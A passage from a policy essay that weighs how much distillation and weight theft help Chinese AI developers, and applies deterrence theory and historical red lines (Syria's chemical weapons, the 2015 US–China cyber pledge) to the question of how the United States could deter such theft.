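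Epoch AI also looked for gains across a broad range of skills but found little good evidence. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

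If "several" means three, the formula for methods gives the same 1.2 years. But that overstates how similar the two are, because a method also works on problems that no existing model can solve, while a distiller mostly learns what its teacher can already do. A developer that is seven months behind and depends on distillation will probably end up somewhat less than seven months behind, but it won't get far ahead.

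### Why the gain to Chinese developers is unknown

Results from models with a few billion weights are weak evidence about DeepSeek's or Moonshot's best models, which are hundreds of times larger and had much stronger training to begin with. CNAS describes the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders can't run it because they don't have the starting model, the developer's other training data or the distilled data, and the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

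Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI test. Distillation could explain this, because programming skills may be easier to extract. But Chinese companies may also have concentrated on programming because customers pay for it.

CNAS therefore relies on indirect evidence. It argues that if distillation weren't helping these companies, their use of it would be "a remarkable strategic error". It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who wrote that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". Finally, it points out that China has few firms selling expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get such data elsewhere.

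This is decent evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs, but not that the gain is large. A company that spends a few million dollars on answers and disguised accounts needs only a small improvement in its model to come out ahead. Even Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the benefit of any particular campaign is hard to measure from outside.

### The argument that the main advances were their own

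Several people who train models think the gain from distillation is small. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the big improvements in recent models came from reinforcement learning, which a developer has to do itself. The model learns from its own attempts in that training, and another model's answers are a poor substitute. Those answers can help a model start solving problems at all, but building good problems and reliable checkers is harder.

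DeepSeek's own research supports this. Alongside R1, it described a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. The method was less efficient and the results were a little odd, but it worked. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and that other developers have widely adopted, and MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. Moonshot also did its own work on Muon and published the results. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress.

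Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that a distilled model can even surpass its teacher, citing the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Any advantage over the teacher must come from the distilled model's own training.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. It now mostly provides the first examples when a model moves into an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, before a long process of further training. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

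OpenAI's later accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*) doesn't contradict this. OpenAI dated that campaign to July, the month Moonshot released K3, so the answers would have been more useful for K3's successor. The argument's weakness is that a small amount of distilled data could have a large effect if it helps a model solve its first problems in a new field and reinforcement learning then multiplies that ability. CNAS describes the process this way. The disagreement is about how long a good developer would need to get started without help, and nobody has published a measurement of this for a large model.

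Events in November 2026 may eventually test Beren's prediction that losing access to American models wouldn't hamper Chinese developers much. OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against distillation, and the US government had restricted Chinese developers' access to chips in overseas data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes both measures as attacks on tactics that Chinese companies had long relied on. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), the measures were delaying major models, including GLM-5.5. These delays are a poor test of Beren's prediction because the chip restrictions came at the same time as the distillation defences.

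*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That estimate covers the loss of chips alone, and no comparable figure exists for losing access to Claude or GPT.

### How much text the distillers collected

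The volume of text is easier to estimate than its effect. On Interconnects, Lambert estimates that the February campaigns involved 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, a rounded total that assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each of the 16 million exchanges. If exchanges were equally long in every campaign, each company's share of the tokens would match its share of the exchanges. By comparison, Epoch AI has estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of data to fine-tune R1.

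| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot, reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion | 42–113 times |
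| DeepSeek, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 113–303 billion | 18–47 times |

CNAS claims that even if the three companies in the February report had split the tokens, each company's share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's data, or about one order of magnitude. The actual split was very unequal, and DeepSeek's share was probably smaller than R1's dataset, though MiniMax's was much larger.

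The assumption of equal length could be wrong. DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to write out detailed reasoning, which takes many tokens, but it also asked for grades, which can be very short. Its exchanges would have had to average about 43,000 tokens to equal R1's dataset. Lambert expected this first campaign to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The July campaign was large enough to matter, if Anthropic's attribution is correct.

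Collecting many tokens doesn't guarantee a large gain. In programming work, a customer's software often sends the same files again with each request, so many of the tokens may be repeats. Lambert also notes that developers use many tokens to clean existing data and keep only a few for training, and that answers from a stronger teacher sometimes make the student worse. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be reasonable. By that standard, MiniMax collected enough for a substantial training programme, but how much it gained depends on what it asked and how it used the answers.

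### Whether the most harmful acts are the easiest to define and prove

The evidence supports only a rough ranking:

| What the rival takes | Likely time saved | How clear the act is | How easy it is to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an unreleased model that speeds up research | Possibly years | Clear | Hard if the thief keeps the model private |
| A complete training pipeline | Perhaps a year, less if others are about to find the same methods | Fairly clear | Possible if the victim has good records |
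| Weights of a public model | About four to nine months | Clear | Hard if the thief keeps the model private |
| A single training method | Usually months | Unclear | Very hard |
| Answers for distillation | Perhaps months in chosen skills, unknown overall | Disputed | Collection is fairly easy to prove, its effect is not |

Stealing an unreleased model is the most damaging act in the table and one of the easiest to define, but it can be hard to prove because the thief can use the weights without showing anyone. Distillation leaves the best records, though it probably does the least harm each time. If officials punish whatever they can prove, most of the penalties will be for distillation.

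Distillation keeps happening, so its harm depends on how often it occurs as well as how bad each instance is. A rival can distil every new American model, and several companies can do it at once. Twenty campaigns that each save a few weeks of work on some skill could together save more time than one theft of a public model's weights, especially if the companies share the results. The savings would partly overlap, though, since many campaigns target the same skills.

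Distillation could still get too much attention because it is visible. In testimony to the Senate in April, Toner (2026) warned that some measures against distillation could divert resources from other important threats. She listed break-ins, insiders and the loss of algorithmic secrets among the ways Chinese companies could get American technology. She preferred measures that help against several of these at once, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

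When a government sets a penalty for distillation, the uncertainty about distillation's value to a rival matters more than the average estimate. A government can be fairly confident that stealing an unreleased model would save a rival a great deal of time, but it can't tell whether MiniMax's 13 million exchanges saved the company a year or a week. If it justified a sanction by the harm done, it would be guessing at the harm. A penalty based on the fraud it could document would be easier to defend.

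## Whether an unclear red line weakens a threat

A government can decide after a theft which offence it can document, but a threat can deter the theft only if the rival has some idea beforehand of which acts will bring retaliation. Many writers on deterrence think a state should make its red lines as clear as it can, because rivals exploit unclear ones. Others think a state can gain by leaving its rival unsure where they are.

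### Limits that both sides can recognise

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote two of the founding books on deterrence, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wanted to know how enemies come to observe limits they have never negotiated, and he began with a puzzle. Two strangers have to meet in New York on a certain day, but they haven't agreed on a time or place and can't contact each other. When Schelling asked a group of people what they would do, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose the booth because they expected the other person to think of it too, not because it was an especially good place to meet.

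Schelling argued that limits in war work in a similar way. Two armies can follow a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, since each can see whether the other has used any. A rule of "some gas" would leave them to work out how much, where and against whom. An army that went slightly over the permitted amount would have no obvious reason to stop there, and its enemy would have no obvious point at which to respond.

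A ban on copying a model's weights is like the ban on poison gas, since any copying violates it. A ban on "industrial-scale" distillation is more like a ban on using too much gas, because it leaves open how much is allowed. A ban on using false accounts to collect training data is closer to a total ban on gas. A ban on learning American training methods is too, but no laboratory could obey it, because researchers read each other's papers and change employers.

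The limit also has to be obvious to both sides. American developers may see their terms of service as an obvious boundary, but China's Ministry of Commerce has called the geographic restrictions in such terms unfair. A red line at any breach of the terms would therefore be obvious mainly to the American side. The two governments are more likely to recognise the same limit if it is set at the theft of files, which neither describes as ordinary engineering.

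### Small steps and grey areas

Schelling thought children had invented the usual way of wearing down a threat, which is to defy it in steps too small to be worth a serious punishment. A child who has been told to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts its feet in. If nobody objects, it stands up, which puts no more of the child in the water than before. Then it starts to wade, and before long the parent is calling to it not to swim out of sight.

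Writers on strategy call this salami tactics, after slicing a sausage thinly. *Salami Tactics* (2021) lists five conditions that make the method attractive to an expanding state: retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, each step is easy, the expanding state can calm fears about what it will do next, and there is more to take.

Distillation meets all five quite well. China can answer sanctions by restricting mineral exports, and nobody can remove what a laboratory's model has learned from Claude. Laboratories can easily get new accounts. They can calm fears by pointing out that American companies distil each other's models too, and each new American model gives them more to distil. Weight theft fits less well. A thief may spread the transfer over weeks to avoid notice, but can't run the model until the whole file is copied.

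Each slice is a small *fait accompli*, a gain that a state takes first and leaves its rival to accept or contest. Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates the idea with an armed criminal who meets a wealthy man holding a wallet. The criminal could shoot the man and take the wallet, or threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over. He could also grab the wallet and bet that the man won't fight to get it back. In that case only the owner needs a believable threat, to prevent the grab.

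Stealing AI is closest to taking something outright, but a land grab is easier to respond to because the victim can see it and at least try to take the land back.

Altman's *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) argues that states in a crisis often look for ways around each other's red lines and take what they can without crossing them. Altman's earlier *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) identifies four weaknesses that make this easier. A line can be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish it from a point slightly further on. It can be imprecise, so that the two sides disagree about what it prohibits. It can be unverifiable, so that the state that drew it can't tell whether anyone has crossed it. And it can be incomplete, leaving open another route to the same gain.

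| Weakness | Stolen weights | Stolen methods | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Hardly, if the line is at a usable copy | Yes, since ideas range from a hint to a whole pipeline | Yes for any number of exchanges, less so for false accounts |
| Imprecise | Only for fragments and altered copies | Yes, unless limited to bulk copying | Yes, if it depends on "industrial-scale" |
| Hard to verify | Yes, if the thief keeps the model private | Yes | Collection is fairly easy to verify, its use in training is not |
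| Incomplete | Omits unauthorised use of a model that stays on its owner's machines | Omits ideas passed on in conversation | Omits answers bought from other customers |

Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 were aimed at a grey area, such as an island between two countries or an unclear stretch of border. That is decent evidence that states prefer grey areas, though the figure doesn't show how many grey areas they left alone. Repeated small seizures by one state from another have been rare over the same period, which suggests that salami tactics are harder than the story of the child implies. Both findings concern land, however, and opening another thousand accounts is much less risky than sending soldiers across a border, so distillers may well use the tactic more than armies do.

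Altman calls a clear public line "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, such as a small force stationed where an attacker can't avoid fighting it. Losses in that force would make it hard for its government to do nothing, which matters more than the force's strength. The closest equivalent in AI policy is probably an automatic sanction, which would make it similarly hard for a president to ignore an identified offence.

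### When a threat is large enough

A simple inequality shows what an unclear line costs. A threat deters a rival if

p × q × C > B

where B is what the rival gains from the act and C is the cost that retaliation would impose on it. The letter p stands for the chance that the victim detects the act and shows who did it, and q for the chance that the victim responds once it has shown this.

Suppose that stealing a model's weights is worth 10 to a rival, that the threatened sanctions would cost it 40, and that p is 0.6. If the rival puts q, the chance of a response, at 0.7, its expected punishment is 0.6 × 0.7 × 40 = 16.8, which is more than 10, so the threat deters. If it puts q at 0.3, the expected punishment is 7.2 and the threat fails, even though the sanctions are equally severe. With these numbers, the threat deters only if the rival puts q above about 0.42.

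A dispute about what the rival took can lower both p and q. Disagreement over the facts mostly lowers p. The p of 0.6 might come from an 80% chance of showing that the rival took something and, given that, a 75% chance of showing that it took the weights. If the rival can plausibly claim that it only distilled the model, the 75% might fall to 50%, which reduces p to 0.4. Disagreement over the red line's wording mostly lowers q, because officials who agree about what happened can still disagree about whether it crossed the line, and allies may not support them. If q also falls, from 0.7 to 0.4, the expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.4 × 40 = 6.4.

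The government could try to make up for this by threatening a heavier penalty. To deter the rival at those odds, C would have to rise from 40 to more than 62.5. But imposing a heavier penalty would also hurt the government more, so the rival may find the threat less believable, and q may fall again.

The inequality leaves out the chance that the victim will punish a rival that has done nothing. If f is the chance of showing the rival to be guilty, wrongly, when it has kept within the limit, then keeping within the limit has an expected cost of its own, f × q × C. The act becomes less attractive only by the difference, so the condition is

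(p − f) × q × C > B

With the first set of numbers and f = 0.3, the left side is 0.3 × 0.7 × 40 = 8.4, and the threat fails. A vague line tends to raise f, because a laboratory that finds a training method on its own, or openly queries an American model from an honest account, can't rule out that Washington will treat this as theft.

Nobody can measure these quantities for DeepSeek or the Chinese government, and real decision-makers may not multiply probabilities. The inequality is still useful for checking a proposal, because a measure that changes none of p, q, C, B or f is unlikely to deter anyone.

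### When several suspects could be guilty

The formula assumes the rival is the only suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a case with several, in which any of them may get a chance to attack one defender. The defender sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible, so she can miss a real attack, react to one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. She gains from retaliating against the guilty attacker but loses from retaliating against an innocent one, so she retaliates only when she is sure enough.

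Their main finding is that the attackers affect each other even though none of them cares what the others do. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any incident and suspects the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they become more aggressive too. In an example from Alexander Wolitzky, reported by MIT News, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity if the United States blames Russia and China after every cyberattack.

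The six Chinese companies in the September advisory are in a similar position. If American officials suspect DeepSeek first whenever they find a distillation campaign, a less famous laboratory can distil at lower risk. It might also route its requests to appear to come from DeepSeek, since Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate the more aggressive members of the group.

Better evidence doesn't always help the defender. It helps if she detects more attacks without making the culprits harder to identify, if she gets fewer false alarms, or if an attack she would have blamed on the wrong party goes undetected instead. But deterrence can weaken if she detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or if she seeks too much certainty.

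An example with invented numbers shows how seeking more certainty can weaken a threat. A government suffers 100 similar intrusions, 80 of them by one country, and retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who is responsible. It can't tell the intrusions apart, so it is 80% sure each time and retaliates against that country after all 100, wrongly in 20 cases. It then acquires a forensic test that proves the country's guilt in 40 intrusions and shows nothing in the other 60. The country carried out 40 of those 60, or 67%, so the government is no longer sure enough to retaliate for them. It now retaliates 40 times and is never wrong, but the country's chance of being punished for each intrusion it carries out has fallen from 100% to 50%.

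Detecting more attacks can similarly backfire. If a government starts to notice intrusions by several countries that leave the same faint traces, those traces become weaker evidence against the country it used to blame.

A government can avoid these losses if it commits in advance to a policy of retaliation and its rivals believe it. Baliga and colleagues find that under the best such policy, the defender retaliates more after some kinds of evidence and perhaps less when it is especially unclear who attacked. Their 2019 article for policymakers, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

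They would also direct the extra retaliation at the attackers that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones. An attacker is easy to deter if its attacks are easy to trace or if a slightly heavier penalty would change its behaviour. Moonshot depends on overseas computing power, so it may be easier to deter than Z.AI, which is already on the Entity List and has less to lose.

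This model covers doubt about who attacked, but the same reasoning seems to apply to doubt about which act took place. Suppose American officials find a Chinese model that behaves much like Claude and know that its developer either stole the weights or distilled Claude through the API. If the two acts are equally common, the officials start with a 50% chance that the weights were stolen, but if distillation is 20 times as common, they start with about 5%. Each distillation campaign therefore makes weight theft slightly harder to identify, which gives even people who care only about weights a reason to act against distillation.

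### The case for leaving the line vague

The usual argument for vagueness is that a rival can treat a precise line as permission for everything just short of it. If the United States promised to retaliate for the theft of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a rival could steal one trained with slightly less and argue that it hadn't crossed the line. Without a stated number, the rival would have to avoid a wider range of models to be safe from retaliation.

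A precise line also limits the options of the state that drew it. A president who has promised full sanctions for any theft of weights must impose them or look weak, even if the stolen model is outdated or trade talks are under way. Precise wording also shows rivals what is worth stealing, as Gekker and colleagues warned.

A precise red line can also draw attention to the wrong thing. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, the political scientist James Lebovic (2016) argued that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to set a red line, because policymakers prefer tangible indicators to questions about the other side's goals. Weights are the most tangible of the three things a rival might take. If Lohn is right that Chinese developers mainly want cheap models that are good enough, even a perfectly clear line around the best American weights would leave out much of what they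 want.

Formal models give the case for vagueness some support. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyse a big power that doesn't know whether a small power has advanced weapons. The small power can pay to develop them, though it may fail, and it can refuse to admit inspectors. Some leaders of the big power would attack only if they thought the small power was unarmed. If inspectors always revealed the truth, an unarmed country would invite attack by these opportunists and so would have a strong reason to arm. If it keeps them guessing, it may be safe without weapons. In a simplified form, an opportunist attacks only if

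a > r × k

where a is the gain from attacking an unarmed country, r the probability that the country is armed, and k the extra cost of attacking if it is. When a is 3 and k is 10, a 31% chance that the weapons exist is enough to prevent the attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt".

The model deals with doubt about a hidden arsenal, so it applies to a vague red line only by analogy. Here the United States is the small power, and its rival is unsure whether the United States will retaliate. In the earlier example, the rival holds back as long as it puts q above 0.42, whether or not the president has decided anything.

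The analogy also shows where deterrence by doubt would fail. A rival that distils every new AI model can see whether the last ten campaigns brought sanctions, so it soon has a fair idea of q. Doubt about the response to weight theft may last much longer, since no publicly documented case has tested it yet. But doubt also leads to mistakes. In the model, some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed. Similarly, a rival might steal weights because it assumed Washington was bluffing, and begin a confrontation that neither government wanted.

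*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* offers a different argument, based on American policy towards Taiwan. If the United States promised neutrality, China would be more likely to attack. If it promised protection, Taiwan might spend less on its own defence. In the basic model, the best policy for deterrence is so ambiguous that nobody can put a probability on American help. Each side then prepares for its own worst case, so China acts as if the United States would fight and Taiwan acts as if it would not.

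AI developers are in something like Taiwan's position. If the government promised to retaliate for every theft of weights, a developer might spend less on security and leave the problem to the State Department. An ambiguous promise would keep the developer careful, but it would deter theft only if the Chinese side assumed that the United States would retaliate. A Chinese laboratory that had watched the Commerce Department suspend its rule on subsidiaries as part of a trade truce might well assume that it wouldn't.

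A state can also be vague about its ability to retaliate. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can't reliably trace attacks but can send signals about its capacity to retaliate. In some outcomes, the defender does better by making those signals unreliable.

### A clear act with an unstated penalty

A government can resolve much of this disagreement by being clear about the act it prohibits and vague about its response. Schelling's and Altman's arguments for clarity are mostly about the act, since a rival that doesn't know what is prohibited can't avoid it and will try to find out what it can get away with. The worry that a clear red line limits a government's options is mostly about the response. For example, a government can state plainly that no state may take the unpublished weights of an American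 model, but leave open whether it would answer with tariffs, sanctions or a cyber operation.

Gekker and colleagues come close to this. They propose a public declaration that is deliberately less specific than the internal policy, but they also write that clear red lines can shape an adversary's behaviour, while keeping response options and intelligence sources secret preserves flexibility. This works only if the declaration specifies which acts cross the line. Otherwise the United States would respond after the event and suffer the consequences of escalation without having prevented anything, which is the outcome Gekker and colleagues want to avoid.

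The combination is fairly easy to apply to weights. The act is clear enough to name, and the value of the stolen model varies so much that a fixed penalty would often be too harsh or too mild. Naming the act needn't reveal much, because every foreign intelligence service already knows that weights are valuable. The declaration doesn't need to list particular models or data centres, which would reveal more.

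Vagueness does more harm when the threat covers training methods. A general threat over "American AI secrets" would cover so much normal research that f would be high, whereas the narrower line, drawn at bulk copying for a state, would keep it low. Officials could almost never prove the theft of a single idea, so a threat against it wouldn't protect such ideas much better than silence, even if silence might seem to permit taking them.

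With distillation, the government can state the penalty as well as the prohibited act, because the campaigns are frequent, the responses are mild enough to carry out, and the threat is aimed at companies that have to plan their spending. A laboratory is more likely to stop using false accounts if it knows that it will lose access to American cloud computing after a third identified campaign than if it has only heard that the administration is exploring measures.

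### Graduated responses

Schelling's remedy for salami tactics was to divide the threat into smaller ones. A parent who threatens one enormous punishment for swimming out of sight has no believable threat against a child who only gets their feet wet. A small, certain penalty for each step is easier to believe, and imposing the first few shows that the later ones will follow.

Suppose the rival in the numerical example can take its gain of 10 in ten steps worth 1 each. Threatening the full cost of 40 over a single step is so disproportionate that the rival may put q at 0.02, making the expected punishment only 0.6 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.48. A penalty of 4 per step is easier to believe. If q is 0.7, the expected punishment is 0.6 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.68, which is more than the step is worth.

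This suits distillation well, and the Just Security and CNAS plans for escalating sanctions both follow the same principle. Gekker and colleagues suggest that independent researchers work out principles for matching hostile acts to levels of response, without turning them into a rigid public list. Their examples are the theft of weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on supply chains and coercion of AI personnel. They don't mention distillation there, but they list it elsewhere in their agenda as a technical threat for security standards to address.

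However, Baliga and colleagues find that although a defender always benefits from a new means of retaliation more destructive than any it had before, adding a less destructive one can sometimes weaken deterrence. A government that can only choose between imposing blocking sanctions and doing nothing may sometimes choose the sanctions. If it can also put a subsidiary on the Entity List, it may do that instead, and the rival will expect the milder response.

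The risk is greatest when the rival can make a serious act look like a lesser one. Suppose the penalty is 40 for weight theft and 4 for distillation, and that a rival caught stealing weights can pass the theft off as distillation half the time. The expected penalty is 22, and the expected punishment is 0.6 × 0.7 × 22 = 9.24, just under the gain of 10. The penalty for weight theft would have deterred the rival by itself, but it fails here because the rival can admit to the lesser offence instead. For the threat to work, the government would have to prove weight theft in more than 55% of the cases it caught.

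A government could respond by raising the penalty for distillation only when there is also evidence of a break-in, such as an unexplained transfer from the victim's servers. Bringing it closer to the penalty for weight theft in every case would be worse, because sanctions that fit the theft of a frontier model would be far too harsh for most distillation. Keeping the penalty for weight theft unstated would also help a little, since a thief couldn't then calculate how much confessing to distillation would reduce its penalty.

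### Escalation ladders in the AI deterrence literature

The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers concerns building a dominant AI system rather than stealing one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival gain a monopoly on AI far beyond human ability. Each would threaten to sabotage a project that came too close, by covertly spoiling its training runs or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

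Hendrycks and colleagues favour clarity. Their measures for keeping the arrangement stable include clearly communicated escalation ladders, which are ordered series of responses that each side understands in advance. But they count defining the thresholds and signalling intent among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and can produce new difficulties with each attempted solution.

Critics doubt that MAIM is clear enough to work. In *Refining MAIM*, the research institute MIRI, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, compares the proposal with the standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence, but credits it with recognising that states will act if a rival develops AI without restriction.

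A "destabilising" AI project is harder to recognise than a stolen file. Progress towards one is gradual, so any threshold would be as ambiguous as "some gas", and the government making the threat would have to judge a system that its rival hadn't finished building. A red line at stolen weights avoids most of these problems because it concerns something the thief has already done.

The two kinds of red line could also interfere with each other. Mutual sabotage requires each state to watch the other's projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues include espionage among the means of deterrence. They also want to protect weights, but mainly from terrorists and small hostile states, and mainly through better security. If the United States threatened to retaliate for any intrusion into a leading developer's network, it would be threatening to punish the spying that shows China how far along an American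 project is, while presumably spying on Chinese projects itself. A threat to retaliate only for copying weights would allow that spying. But an intruder who plans to copy the weights may behave like an ordinary spy until the transfer begins, so the developer would often have to decide how to react before knowing the intruder's aim.

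## What past red lines and the 2025-2026 accusations show

Two earlier American red lines had the problems the theory predicts. President Obama's warning about Syria's chemical weapons left unclear what quantity was forbidden, and whether a theft broke the 2015 agreement between the United States and China on cyber theft depended on the thief's purpose. For nearly two years, American officials have accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, but they have not settled what the penalty would be.

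### Syria's chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked President Obama about the chemical weapons held by Bashar al-Assad's government, which was fighting a civil war in Syria. Obama replied that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculus.

Schelling's rule of "no gas" was clear, but Obama's phrase reopened the question of how much. It also covered moving the weapons, which an army might do just to keep them away from rebels, and Obama promised only to think again. Officials later told The New York Times that the remark was unscripted, and that the idea had been to frighten Assad without committing the president to a particular response. The penalty was therefore deliberately vague, though Obama seems not to have intended to be vague about which acts would trigger it.

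By April 2013 the wording had changed. The White House told senators that the red line was the use of chemical weapons or their transfer to terrorists, and no longer mentioned a quantity. Several small attacks had been reported by then. At Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, gas killed about 20 people in March, and the government and the rebels blamed each other. The White House said that intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, but that it needed firmer evidence before acting. In June it announced that the agencies now had high confidence, and estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people so far. It responded by promising the rebels more help, including military support.

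At first, the weak point was a lack of proof. After June, the White House said it had proof, but little followed, and Assad could see that.

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The US government blamed Assad's forces and counted 1,429 dead, though some other estimates were in the hundreds. Obama decided on air strikes, then announced that he would first ask Congress, which looked likely to refuse. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea, and within a week the two countries had agreed on a plan. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

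Assad may have crossed the line out of desperation rather than through salami tactics, using the small attacks to test it first. The order of events fits salami tactics, but the US government's own assessment of the August attack pointed to his frustration at failing to drive the rebels out of the Damascus suburbs. A ruler who fears losing his capital has much to gain from a forbidden weapon, and might have ignored even a perfectly worded threat.

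The same threat did more to remove Syria's chemical weapons than to prevent their use. In a 2020 *Security Studies* article, Wyn Bowen, Jeffrey Knopf and Matthew Moran treated these as two separate attempts at coercion, a failed one to deter Assad and a largely successful one to make him disarm. The success was incomplete, because Syrian forces later attacked towns with chlorine and used sarin again in April 2017. Even carrying out a threat did not reliably deter further attacks. President Trump answered the April 2017 attack with 59 cruise missiles, and another chemical attack followed a year later.

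### Whether Syria damaged American credibility

Two of Obama's defence secretaries, Leon Panetta and Chuck Hagel, said afterwards that his failure to strike had hurt American credibility. Other critics blamed it for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. Obama replied in a 2016 interview with The Atlantic that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president and more than 100,000 American troops were in Iraq. Bush's clear willingness to use force had not deterred that invasion.

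Political scientists were arguing about this years before Syria. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how leaders judged their opponents' threats in several crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they looked at whether the opponent had the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. On that view, Vladimir Putin would have considered how much Crimea mattered to the United States rather than what Obama had done about Syria.

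Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Using data on many international disputes, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. But a pattern that holds on average doesn't establish the cause of a particular invasion, so it doesn't show that events in Syria led to the invasion of Crimea. Russia had strong reasons of its own to want the peninsula.

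The claim about Crimea assumes a lot, because a reputation would have to carry over from one adversary to another and from gas attacks to annexation. A Chinese laboratory deciding whether to distil the next American model can make a much easier inference from how the same administration responded to the last campaign.

### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement did not cover hacking for other purposes, because the United States also spied on foreign governments and companies and did not want to stop. American officials maintained that they did not pass what they learned to American businesses.

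Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the background-check records of more than 20 million people from its personnel office. The pledge did not cover this theft, one of the most damaging intrusions in American history, because the records were useful to spies, not companies.

The pledge did have a threat behind it. The Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for hacking American companies. In the weeks before Xi's visit, The Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms that had benefited from stolen secrets. Shortly afterwards, Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate.

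In June 2016 the security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn*, a study of 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The number of networks these groups were breaking into fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. This is probably the best evidence that a red line against digital theft can work, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and the American indictments and threats of sanctions. The pledge may have confirmed a change that was already under way.

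The count also covers only the break-ins FireEye could see. The company thought the remaining hackers had become more focused and were still getting into corporate networks, so part of the fall could be due to hackers hiding their break-ins better.

CrowdStrike, a competitor, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in October 2015. It reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers (five technology companies and two drug companies) in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the very next day. CrowdStrike said it had stopped the intruders before they took anything, so it had to infer their purpose from their choice of victims. A drug company is a likely target for commercial theft, though an intelligence service might have other reasons to break into one.

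### Arguing about purpose

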